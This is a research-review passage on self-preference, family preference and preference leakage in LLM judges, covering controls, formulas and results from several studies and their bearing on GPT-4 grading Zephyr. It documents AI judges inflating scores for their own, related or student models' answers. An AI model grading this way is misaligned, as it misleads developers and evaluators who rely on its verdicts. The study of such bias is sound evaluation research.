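*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with known answers to separate justified votes from unjustified ones. Eleven judges from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families answered 500 math problems, 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions from MMLU and a set of programming tasks. Each judge then compared its answers with those of seven other models, including GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. It saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

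Better models voted for themselves more often, and they also judged more accurately. A model's accuracy at answering correlated with its accuracy at judging, with coefficients from 0.71 to 0.90 depending on the task. On questions where exactly one of the two answers was correct, the largest Qwen model, Qwen2.5-72B, was right about 97% of the time when it voted for its own math answer and 84% of the time when it voted for its own answer to a knowledge question.

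When its own math answer was wrong and the rival's was right, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer 86% of the time. The rate was 73% on the knowledge questions and 63% on the programming tasks. Chen and colleagues call this harmful self-preference, which is u in the formula above. They found that it tended to be higher in stronger models.

Both findings can be true at once because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a judge's answer is the correct one on 95 of 100 questions, and that it votes for itself on 90 of those and on four of the other five. Then 90 of its 94 votes for itself, or 96%, are justified, but it also votes for 80% of its wrong answers. The 96% matters more for an overall win rate, while the 80% matters more to anyone who relies on the judge to find errors.

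The harmful rate also depended strongly on the rival model. On the knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-72B always preferred its own wrong answer to a correct one by Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, but did so only 21% of the time against correct answers by GPT-4o. A bias toward its own text alone wouldn't produce such a difference. A small model may reach the right answer with poor reasoning or by luck, so a judge that can't tell which answer is correct has some grounds to distrust the small model's.

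### Comparing one wrong answer with another

Roytburg and colleagues raise a more basic objection. The judge finds the questions it answered wrongly hard, so it may vote for its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. It might do the same if another model had written that answer. Zheng and colleagues had already seen GPT-4 make this kind of mistake with other models' answers. They showed it answers by LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B to ten math questions, in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 trials.

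To separate the two explanations, Roytburg and colleagues add a control. They take a question on which the judge's answer is worse than a rival's and record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer. They then replace that answer with one by a third model that is also worse than the rival's, and record the vote again:

$$d(x) = p_x(J, R) - p_x(K, R)$$

On question x, p_x is the probability that the judge votes for the first of the two answers in parentheses. The answers come from the judge (J), the rival (R) and the third model (K), and d is the judge's extra support for its own answer. The subtraction should leave only the part of the vote that depends on the answer being the judge's own. On the math problems, for example, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54.1% and other models' wrong answers about 34%, which leaves 20 points of self-preference.

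Roytburg et al. applied this control to four earlier experiments, including those of Panickssery et al. and Chen et al. They report that uncertainty on hard questions accounts for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. Their conclusion puts the part that survives the control at 10.4%, although their abstract seems to give 89.6% for that part.

The 89.6% is an average of percentage reductions. The paper lists results for 54 combinations of a judge and a task, and the published figure matches a simple average over 50 of them, without the four for news summaries. Including those four raises the average to 93.5%. Some judges supported their own wrong answers less than other models' wrong answers, and these cases count as reductions of more than 100%. Capping every reduction at 100% would lower the average over the 50 combinations to about 85%. The control removes most of the measured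 effect in all three calculations.

It doesn't remove the effect everywhere. In 28 of the 54 combinations, the judge still supported its own worse answers significantly more than other models' worse answers. These included all six results for translation and truthfulness, seven of eleven on MMLU and five of eight on AlpacaEval prompts. Only two of eleven remained significant on the math problems, though some of those samples were very small, such as the 20 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-72B.

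The results for news summaries were the opposite. When GPT-4's summary was worse than a rival's, GPT-4 gave it 18 to 23 points less support than it gave other models' summaries that were also worse than the rival's. This casts doubt on Panickssery and colleagues' evidence that GPT-4 favors itself, but doesn't settle the matter. The other models were large and mostly newer, such as Llama-3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3, so their summaries may have been better than GPT-4's even when both were worse than the rival's. GPT-5, another OpenAI model, decided which summaries were worse. The comparison also included only 59 worse summaries by GPT-4 for one dataset and 104 for the other.

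The control can also overstate self-preference. The judge may easily detect the error in a third model's wrong answer but miss the error in its own because it makes the same mistake again when judging. It would then support its own answer more, regardless of who wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by keeping only third models that had given the same wrong final answer as the judge. Averaged over math, knowledge and programming, Llama-3.3-70B still gave its own version 13 points more support, Qwen2.5-32B 12 points and Qwen2.5-72B 8 points. Most smaller judges showed no extra support for themselves. The larger judges must have favored something in the wording or reasoning of their own answers.

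The subtraction may also remove a style preference that matters for open chat models. If a judge favors a style that the third model also uses, the control counts that preference as ordinary error. Leaving out third models made by the judge's developer changed the results little, but models from different developers can also write alike.

### Newer measurements and attempts to reduce the bias

Researchers have since tried other ways to hold quality constant. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) uses answers to medical questions and compares the rank a judge gives its own answer with the average rank outside judges give that answer. If a judge ranks its answer second and the others rank it third on average, its bias on that question is one place. Because both ranks are for the same answer, a model that writes good answers isn't counted as biased just for ranking them highly. But the outside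 judges may have knowledge that the judge lacks, and then the gap reflects that lack as well as favoritism.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead looked for pairs of equally good answers. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each answer from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. In one such pair, both answers recommended cleaning a showerhead by tying a bag of vinegar around it, and they differed mainly in presentation. The researchers then measured how often a judge chose its own answer from such pairs, and subtracted a baseline measured on pairs that didn't include its own answer.

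They found that more capable judges were often no less biased, and sometimes more so. This agrees with the pattern Roytburg and colleagues found among their larger judges. The matching is imprecise, however. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average when they rated the same answer, about twice the margin within which two answers counted as equal. In a check on deliberately difficult cases, people agreed with the automatic sorting into equal and unequal pairs 80% of the time, so some "equal" pairs must have contained a better answer.

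Chae and colleagues' story task gives the clearest negative result. Without labels, seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points on the seven-point scale, but nearly all the other judges also rated its selections highly. The researchers used a regression to adjust for how good each model's selections were and how strict each judge was, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same few scores. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points, indistinguishable from zero.

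A simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, so similarity between the selections doesn't explain this result. Models therefore don't automatically favor their own choices, but the finding doesn't carry over directly to chat answers because the task removed the wording and layout that a judge might like. Judges that look at pictures as well as text have shown the bias more consistently. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports self-preference in every model tested, at a relatively low level in GPT-4o.

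Having the judge reason before it votes may reduce self-preference. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-7B preferred its own wrong math answers 57% of the time when it gave only a verdict, and 19% when it first reasoned step by step. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rate fell from 71% to 56%, and it was 35% for a version of that model trained for long reasoning. The reductions were smaller on knowledge questions.

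Some of this improvement probably comes from better judgment in general. When Roytburg and colleagues subtracted the votes for other models' wrong answers, reasoning no longer had a consistent effect. On the math problems, Qwen2.5-7B's remaining self-preference was 9 points without reasoning and 19 points with it. On the knowledge questions, Llama-3.3-70B's remaining self-preference fell from 23 points to 10 with reasoning. GPT-4's short explanation before each MT-Bench rating may therefore improve its accuracy, but it is not a reliable way to remove self-preference.

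Yang and colleagues had more success with a different prompt, which told judges to compare answers on one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, before reaching a result. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average without retraining. UltraFeedback's four separate ratings resemble this method, but Zephyr's pairs relied on GPT-4's single overall score.

### How large the effect is for chat answers

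AlpacaEval's prompts most closely match the way developers scored open chat models. Roytburg and colleagues took the answers and verdicts for these prompts from *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which measures self-preference as the judge's own preference minus that of a neutral "gold" judge. Since open-ended prompts have no answer key, a majority of three models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) decided which answer was better. The table shows how often each judge voted for the worse of two answers, first when it had written that answer and then when another model had. The third column is calculated from the other two.

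| Judge | Vote for its own worse answer | Self-preference after the control | Vote for another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points | 43.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points | 10.4% |
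| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1% | 6.8 points | 32.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 43.5% | 22.9 points | 20.6% |

Like the coin in the earlier example, the smallest Qwen judges support worse answers about half the time, whoever wrote them. Larger Qwen judges make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes favor their own answers. For Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma-2-9B, about half of the original effect remains after the control, far more than the average of 10.4%.

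These figures cover only prompts where the judge's own answer was worse, so the effect on the overall win rate is smaller. If a judge's answers were worse on half of all prompts, the self-preference in the table would raise its win rate by about 2 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 6 for Qwen2.5-32B and 11 for Gemma-2-9B. The gain would be slightly larger if the judge also favored its own answers too strongly when they were better. A reasonable estimate is therefore that a capable judge grading its own chat answers adds a few points to its win rate, and around ten in the worst measured case. The 10% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 is near the top of that range, but their study did not control for ordinary errors. No study with that control tested GPT-4 on chat answers.

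Self-preference in this strict sense can't have raised Zephyr's benchmark scores directly, because GPT-4 was grading Zephyr's answers, not its own. On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own, so self-preference would lower a student model's win rate. It could have helped Zephyr only indirectly, if GPT-4 favored its own answers when it labeled the preference data or if Zephyr's answers had come to resemble GPT-4's.

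## Favoring related models and familiar text

GPT-3.5-turbo wrote Zephyr's supervised data. GPT-4's bias toward its own text could therefore have raised Zephyr's grades through that data only if the bias extends to text by related models, and then to text by models trained on their output. The first of these extensions is family preference, in which a judge favors answers by other models in its family more than their quality warrants.

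### Why a strong family makes its judge look biased

A family that writes better answers deserves more support from every judge, including its own. Checking whether a judge supports its own family's answers more than other families' answers is therefore an unreliable test of favoritism, and *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) showed how badly it can mislead.

The researchers used a larger and a smaller model from each of four open families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. No judge scored its own answers. The 194 prompts came from MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests from real users. The four families gave six pairs of answers to each prompt, and a judge from each family compared every pair in both orders, for 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. An answer earned 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, averaged over the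 two orders. A family's support from a judge is its average score over all its pairs, so 0.5 is an average result.

The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.620 and the other three families' answers 0.46 on average, a gap of 0.16. The Yi judge's gap was about zero. Differences in answer quality could explain why the Qwen judge looks heavily biased and the Yi judge looks fair by this measure, since Qwen wrote the strongest answers of the four families and Yi the weakest. Across the families, the gap had a correlation of 0.95 with the estimated strength of each family's answers.

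The problem becomes clear if the support that judge j gives to family c has three parts:

$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

Here b_c is how far family c's answers are above or below average with all four judges, and γ_jc is the extra support that comes from this particular combination of judge and family. Both add up to zero across the four families, and γ also adds up to zero across the four judges. For a family f, there are two possible comparisons:

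$$P(f,f) - \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{c \neq f} P(f,c) = \tfrac{4}{3}\,(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$$

$$P(f,f) - \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f) = \tfrac{4}{3}\,\gamma_{ff}$$

The first comparison keeps the same judge and changes the answering family, so it includes b_f, the family's quality. The second changes the judge for a single answering family, so b_f cancels. (The factor of 4/3 appears because, when four numbers add up to zero, the average of any three is minus one third of the fourth.) In the second comparison, Qwen gets 0.620 from its own judge and an average of 0.544 from the other three. The difference, 0.076, is Qwen's lift.

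| Answering family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Lift | Result of the obvious test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.16 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.06 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.06 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | 0.00 |

### How much weight the lift can bear

The overall lift was 6.7 percentage points, with lifts for the four families ranging from 3.4 to 8.4. The other three judges aren't a neutral baseline, though, since each may favor its own family at the expense of the one being compared. If all four did so equally, a judge would give its own family about 5 points more than a neutral judge would, because the lift would be 4/3 of that difference.

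Inconsistent judging makes the size of this favoritism harder to estimate. In 55.4% of cases, a judge picked a different winner when the two answers swapped places. The Gemma judge did this 78.8% of the time, more often than random guessing would, so it must often have chosen by position. Conflicting verdicts count as half a point for each side, which hides any favoritism on those pairs. When Awuni and colleagues kept only the consistent pairs, the lift rose to 21.1 points, but those pairs came disproportionately from the more consistent judges.

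Position bias can also imitate family preference. A judge that always picked the first answer would give every family 0.5. The Yi judge gave Yi 0.497, while the others gave it 0.421, so position bias alone could have produced Yi's lift. It can't fully explain Gemma's lift, because the Gemma judge gave its own family 0.543. The Qwen judge was the most consistent of the four. Consistency alone raises a judge's score for a strong family, so it may account for part of Qwen's lift. Without the Qwen judge, the overall lift falls to 3.7 points. Across 72 variants of the analysis, the overall lift ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points.

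They also checked the result against human opinion. Two language researchers compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them, and agreed on 266. Of these, 248 could be matched with verdicts from all four model judges. On those pairs, the odds that a judge supported an answer were about 45% higher if the answer came from the judge's own family. Adjusting for the human verdict left this figure almost unchanged, at 47%. The check is independent of the model judges, but it is rough. The researchers disagreed on a third of the pairs, and a third annotator's labels were too unreliable to use. Adjusting for such noisy labels can account for only some of the differences in quality between answers.

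For scale, Awuni and colleagues compared the lift with the gaps between adjacent models in the AlpacaEval 2 top ten. The median gap was 1.09 points, and the lift was larger than eight of the nine gaps. This doesn't mean the leaderboard's order is wrong, because a lift compares several judges, while AlpacaEval 2 uses one judge and one rival model. But a bias much smaller than the lift would be enough to swap two adjacent models if it favored the lower one.

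### Whether GPT-4 favors GPT-3.5

None of those four judges was an OpenAI model. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, did test GPT judges, along with judges from the Claude, Llama and Mistral families. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and three trained people rated each of the 5,364 answers on qualities such as completeness, correctness and helpfulness. The same nine models then rated all the answers. The researchers fitted a regression to these ratings, which in simplified form is:

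$$\text{rating} = a_j + \beta_j S + \kappa_j\,[\text{own answer}] + \lambda_F\,[\text{relative's answer}]$$

S is the average human rating. The term a_j allows for a judge that scores all answers high, and β_j for one that responds more or less strongly to quality, which helps with inconsistent judges. The terms in brackets equal 1 when the description applies and 0 otherwise. Family preference is λ_F, the number of extra points a judge gives to a related model's answer compared with another answer that people rated equally highly.

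GPT and Claude judges gave extra points to related models, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small in absolute terms, but they could change the ranking because most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The human ratings are again a weak point. The annotators' agreement, corrected for chance, averaged only 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement. If the ratings miss real differences in quality, the regression can count those differences as favoritism. If judges of every family rate GPT answers higher than people do, the regression would also count that shared taste as family preference in the GPT judges. Spiliopoulou and colleagues partly ruled this out by replacing the human ratings with those of another family's judges, and the preference of GPT and Claude judges for models from their own families remained substantial.

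A smaller analysis in the same paper comes closest to Zephyr's case. It used existing data in which crowdworkers, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 had rated answers by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude v1.3 and a Cohere model. GPT-4 showed family preference, and its only relative in the data was GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4 also judged Zephyr, and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote its supervised data, though not necessarily in the same versions. With only one relative, the analysis can't show whether GPT-4 favors its whole family or just GPT-3.5 Turbo's style. It also lacks the check with another family's ratings, so GPT-4's preference may be one that other judges share.

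### Where the results disagree

The two studies differ on Llama. Awuni and colleagues found a lift for it, the smallest of the four, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 6.0 points. They also asked judges to choose between two answers, whereas Spiliopoulou and colleagues asked for separate ratings. Direct comparison seems to increase bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found self-preference significantly more severe when judges compared answers than when they rated them separately or checked them against a list of criteria.

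They also measured family preference, leaving out each judge's own answers. They counted how often the judge marked a criterion as met when the answer had failed it. The table gives this rate for answers from related models divided by the rate for answers from unrelated models, so 1 means no family preference.

| Judge | Programming tests | Medical conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.91 | 1.37 |
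| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.62 | 0.89 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.20 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.18 | 1.06 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.04 | 1.10 |

The Llama judge was too lenient with code from related models and comparatively strict with their medical answers, so a family's bias can change direction with the task. GPT-5's ratio on programming is so large partly because GPT-5 judged 97% of these criteria correctly. It made so few mistakes about unrelated models that a modest number about the related model, gpt-oss-120b, produces a large ratio. Gpt-oss-120b is also a strong model, so its errors may be harder to spot.

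*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent advantage for a judge's own family. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded explanations of how small neural networks work, written by AI agents that ran on four different models. Each judge accepted slightly more of its own model's task descriptions than the other judge did. But on explanations of individual network components, GPT-5.4 gave its own model's work only 0.48 out of 1, while Gemini gave the same work 0.58. This is weak evidence about family preference, because there were only two judges and the comparison involved their own models rather than related ones. The judges also had a correct answer to compare each explanation with, which left less room for their own preferences.

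Other small checks had mixed results. *Re-Search* (2026) scores models in a questioning game about research ideas, and each of three judges rated its own family 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other judges did. For two of those judges, however, the only model from their family was the judge itself. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a large Qwen judge was 2.78% less favorable to a small Qwen model than the other judges were. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports no detectable family preference in Qwen and Granite judges that scored a dental hygiene coach.

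The largest effect comes from *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, in which two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions from physicians and ranked all eight answers. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. A family's two judges placed their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. The second figure includes both the judges' own answers and their relatives', but the two effects can be roughly separated by using both figures. Let s be the advantage a judge gives its own answer, and r the advantage it gives its relative's answer, both measured against judges from other families. The second figure is the average of s and r. The first is s minus r/7, because one of the seven other judges is the relative, which also favors the answer by r. If all eight models count equally, a judge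 favors its relative's answer by about 1.2 places and its own by about 1.4.

A related model would then gain nearly as much as the judge itself. Family preference is therefore a serious possibility for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, although the models in this test are much newer. The physicians' review of the answers was incomplete, so some of the advantage may reflect medical standards that related models share and experts would endorse.

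These results are evidence that some judges, particularly GPT judges, favor models from their own family, but not that judges do so in general. An effect of a few points is plausible for chat answers, and its size and direction depend on the judge, the task and the method.

### The familiarity account

Why would a judge favor a relative's answers when it doesn't know who wrote them? One explanation is that judges like text they find predictable. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a given model:

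$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x,\, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})\right)$$

The model reads the prompt x and then the answer y, and at each of the n tokens it assigns a probability to the token that comes next. The perplexity is 2 if it gives every token a probability of one half, and 4 if it gives every token one quarter. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity under that model because it writes by choosing tokens it gives high probability. Related models probably learned from similar text, so they may also assign low perplexity to each other's answers.

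*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* tested this account with conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers by two anonymous models. It first compared each judge's verdicts with people's votes on pairs that included the judge's own answer. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. This difference of 52 percentage points probably overstates the bias, since people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these comparisons and some of the exceptions may have been close calls or careless votes.

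In one example from the study, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5-turbo listed some, while its relative GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the objects around the user. The human voter and GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the direct answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own. GPT-4 therefore doesn't necessarily favor a related model's answer when the alternative is its own.

The researchers then compared the perplexity of the two answers in each pair. They had to leave out GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo because they had no access to the probabilities those models assign to a given text. Five of the six open judges tended to choose the more predictable answer, and four did so more strongly than people. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models showed the same pattern in a follow-up test. For most judges, it made little difference whether the predictable answer was their own. These results support the familiarity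 account for open models, but applying it to GPT-4 is an inference.

Awuni and colleagues extended the test to related models. They recorded the probability that each judge assigned to the first 400 characters of every answer. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for other families' answers, which correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4. When they added this difference in predictability to a regression that already included answer quality and length, the coefficient for belonging to the same family fell 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. The odds of a judge supporting its own family were 35% higher before this adjustment and 12% higher after it, and the remaining effect was still statistically significant.

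The 61% figure is an association, which doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference. Shared training data could make a related model's text predictable to the judge and, separately, train both models toward the same standard for a good answer. Predictable text may also be clearer or more accurate. In this kind of regression, adding a variable can also change the other coefficients for purely mathematical reasons. A direct test would vary how predictable the answers are to the judge while keeping their quality the same.

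Other results suggest that familiarity is only part of the explanation. Pombal and colleagues compared answers that were about equally predictable to the judge. Among the most predictable quarter, judges still wrongly passed their own failed code 1.48 times as often as unrelated models' code, though for medical answers the ratio was only 1.03. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and a judge's preference when the two answers were in different languages. Chae and colleagues count the lack of self-preference in their story task as evidence against the familiarity explanation, though that task left little room for one answer's wording to be more familiar to a judge than another's.

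### What familiarity predicts for a student

If judges favor familiar text, a student model can benefit without belonging to the judge's family. A student trained on GPT-3.5-turbo's dialogues will write more like GPT-3.5-turbo, and if such text is predictable to GPT-4, GPT-4 should rate the student higher than its answers deserve. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* offers some support for this idea. Its judges of image captions favored other models in certain families, and the researchers tentatively attribute this to reused components and overlapping training data.

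The student's advantage should usually be smaller than that of a model from the judge's own family, because a student imitates imperfectly and keeps some habits from its base model. The advantage should grow as the imitation improves, and shrink when the student's text is less predictable to the judge's family. It should also matter more on MT-Bench than on AlpacaEval, where the rival's text may be even more familiar to the judge than the student's.

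## Preference leakage: favoring models trained on a relative's text

Preference leakage occurs when a judge favors a student model because the student was trained on text written by the judge or one of its relatives. The familiarity account predicts this effect. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) introduced the term in *Preference Leakage* and measured the effect on students they had trained themselves, so they knew which model had written each student's data.

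Researchers distinguish three relations between the model that writes the training data and the judge. The writer can be the judge itself, as when GPT-4o answers the training prompts and later grades the model trained on those answers. The writer can have inherited from the judge, meaning it learned from the judge's output before writing its own answers. Or the two can be different models from one family, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo.

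Unlike in the family preference that Awuni and colleagues measured, the student in preference leakage can come from any developer. A judge can also pick up a preference for the model that wrote its training data. Some open judges learned to grade from GPT-4's verdicts and comments, and *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that such judges come to favor GPT-4's answers.

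### Six students and three judges

Li and colleagues drew 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and had GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answer them. They then trained one copy of Mistral-7B and one copy of Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. The three models trained from each base model therefore differed only in which model had written their training answers.

The three writers then served as judges and compared every pair of students that shared a base model, rather than comparing each student with GPT-4 Turbo. The questions came from AlpacaEval 2 and from Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts that produces model rankings similar to those of human voters. Judges could declare a tie on Arena-Hard but not on AlpacaEval 2.

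Judges that responded only to quality and had the same standards would all produce roughly the same win rate for a given pair of student models. If each judge instead favored the student trained on its own text, the win rate would depend on which of the two models that wrote the training data was judging.

### Working out the leakage score

On AlpacaEval 2, the Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's outputs beat the one trained on Gemini's in 55.1% of comparisons when GPT-4o was the judge, but in only 36.8% when Gemini judged the same answers. Each judge preferred the model trained on its own outputs.

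The leakage score expresses this disagreement relative to the students' average win rates:

$$\mathrm{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W_{ii}-A_i}{A_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-A_j}{A_j}\right], \qquad A_i=\frac{W_{ii}+W_{ji}}{2}, \qquad A_j=\frac{W_{jj}+W_{ij}}{2}$$

W_ji is the win rate that judge j gives the student of model i, and A_i is that student's average win rate under the two judges. GPT-4o's student averages 45.95%, and GPT-4o gives it a win rate 9.15 points above that, a difference equal to 19.9% of the average. Gemini's student receives 63.2% from Gemini and 44.9% from GPT-4o, an average of 54.05%. Gemini's figure is also 9.15 points above the average, or 16.9% of it. The score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, which is 18.4%.

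The score is so close to the 18.3-point gap only because the students are well matched. Without ties, the formula simplifies to

$$\mathrm{PLS} = \frac{d}{4m(1-m)}$$

where d is the gap between the two judges' win rates for one student and m is that student's average win rate. The denominator is 1 when m is one half and shrinks as the match becomes more uneven. The Mistral students of Llama and Gemini have a higher score than the pair above, 19.8%, even though their judges are only 16.9 points apart. Ties can exaggerate small gaps further by lowering both win rates. On Arena-Hard, Llama's student won 14.6% of comparisons under Llama and 9.2% under Gemini. That gap of 5.4 points enters the score as 22.7%.

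The score also combines the biases of two judges. If GPT-4o and Gemini favored their own students equally, each would add about 9 points to its student's win rate, not 18.

### Which pairs show leakage

In an appendix, Li and colleagues added Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which brings the number of pairs to six. The table gives each pair's score averaged over the two benchmarks.

| The two writers, also the judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
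|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −2.7% | 1.7% |
| Gemini and Claude | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| Llama and Claude | −3.5% | 0.9% |

The first three rows are the main experiment, and both of its clearly positive pairs include Gemini. GPT-4o with Llama is close to zero, and probably closer than the table's −2.7%. That figure includes an Arena-Hard score of −6.7%, but the win rates Li and colleagues published for that comparison give −1.5%.

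One unusual judge could produce this pattern. Suppose Gemini rewards different qualities in an answer than GPT-4o and Llama do, and its student has learned to produce them. Gemini would then disagree with both other judges about that student, and the scores would be positive even if GPT-4o and Llama had no bias. A positive score means that two judges disagree in favor of their own students. It doesn't show which judge is wrong, or whether they simply have different standards.

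The pairing of GPT-4o with Claude weakens this objection, because it scores above 10% for both base models without involving Gemini. But that result is hard to reconcile with the near-zero scores GPT-4o and Claude each get when paired with Llama. If GPT-4o and Claude each favored their own students by 5 or 6 points, Llama would have to be biased against its own students by about as much.

The positive results are otherwise fairly stable. When Li and colleagues reworded the judges' instructions, the AlpacaEval 2 score for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 18.4% to 16.5%. The Arena-Hard score changed more, rising from 28.7% to 38.7%. Leakage also appeared in Chinese, where a Qwen-3-8B student averaged 32.1%, compared with 25.7% in English.

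### What people preferred

To find out which judges were wrong, Li and colleagues had three trained annotators compare the Mistral students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval 2 questions and took the majority vote. The table shows how often the first student in each row won.

| Students compared | People | GPT-4o | Llama | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's against Gemini's | 53.0% | 58.4% | 49.4% | 40.2% |
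| GPT-4o's against Llama's | 62.0% | 67.8% | 72.1% | 76.2% |
| Llama's against Gemini's | 36.0% | 46.0% | 39.0% | 17.1% |

Gemini differed most from people, favoring its own student in both comparisons. It gave that student 12.8 points more than people did against GPT-4o's student, and 18.9 points more against Llama's. With 100 questions, the human figures have a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so chance probably doesn't explain Gemini's results. Gemini may have applied different standards from the human annotators, who agreed with each other 78.6% of the time.

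The evidence of leakage is weaker for GPT-4o. It gave its own student 5.4 points more than people did in one comparison and 5.8 points more in the other, both within the margin of error. The 5.8-point difference is also weak evidence because Llama and Gemini favored GPT-4o's student over Llama's by even more. All three judges apparently share a preference for something in that student's answers that people value less.

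The 5.4-point figure has better support. On all 805 AlpacaEval 2 prompts, Llama, as an outside judge, rated the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini almost even, with 49.5% for GPT-4o's. GPT-4o favored its own student by 5.6 points more than Llama did, and Gemini favored its own by 12.7 points more. For the Qwen students, the differences were 5.4 and 13.1 points. About 5 points is therefore a reasonable estimate of GPT-4o's bias toward its own student when it compares that student with Gemini's. This is close to the 6.7-point advantage that Awuni and colleagues found for models from the judge's own family.

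The Llama judge showed no consistent favoritism. It gave its own student 10.1 points less than people did against GPT-4o's student, and 3 points more against Gemini's. The Llama and GPT-4o judges both overrated GPT-4o's student, which explains their near-zero leakage score better than fairness on both sides would. A leakage score near zero doesn't show that a pair of judges is unbiased, because the score misses any bias they share.

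Li and colleagues at first proposed a different explanation, that GPT-4o favors Llama models and that Llama's students had inherited the qualities it favors. The votes give this only mixed support. GPT-4o rated Llama's student 10 points higher than people did when the rival was Gemini's student, but 5.8 points lower than people did when the rival was GPT-4o's own student.

### How the relation between writer and judge matters

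To save money, Li and colleagues ran most of their follow-up tests only on the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. The results therefore reflect Gemini's strong bias as well as GPT-4o's weaker one, so comparisons between conditions are more informative than any single score.

| Relation between writer and judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
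| Inheritance, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, the existing students answered 30,000 prompts, and a second generation of students was trained on those answers. The second generation was not trained on any text written by GPT-4o or Gemini, yet the scores were nearly as high as for the first. The features the judges favored persisted through two rounds of training, even when the prompts changed. Open datasets often include answers by models that had learned from OpenAI's text, so a developer can avoid GPT-4's answers and still pass on some of their features.

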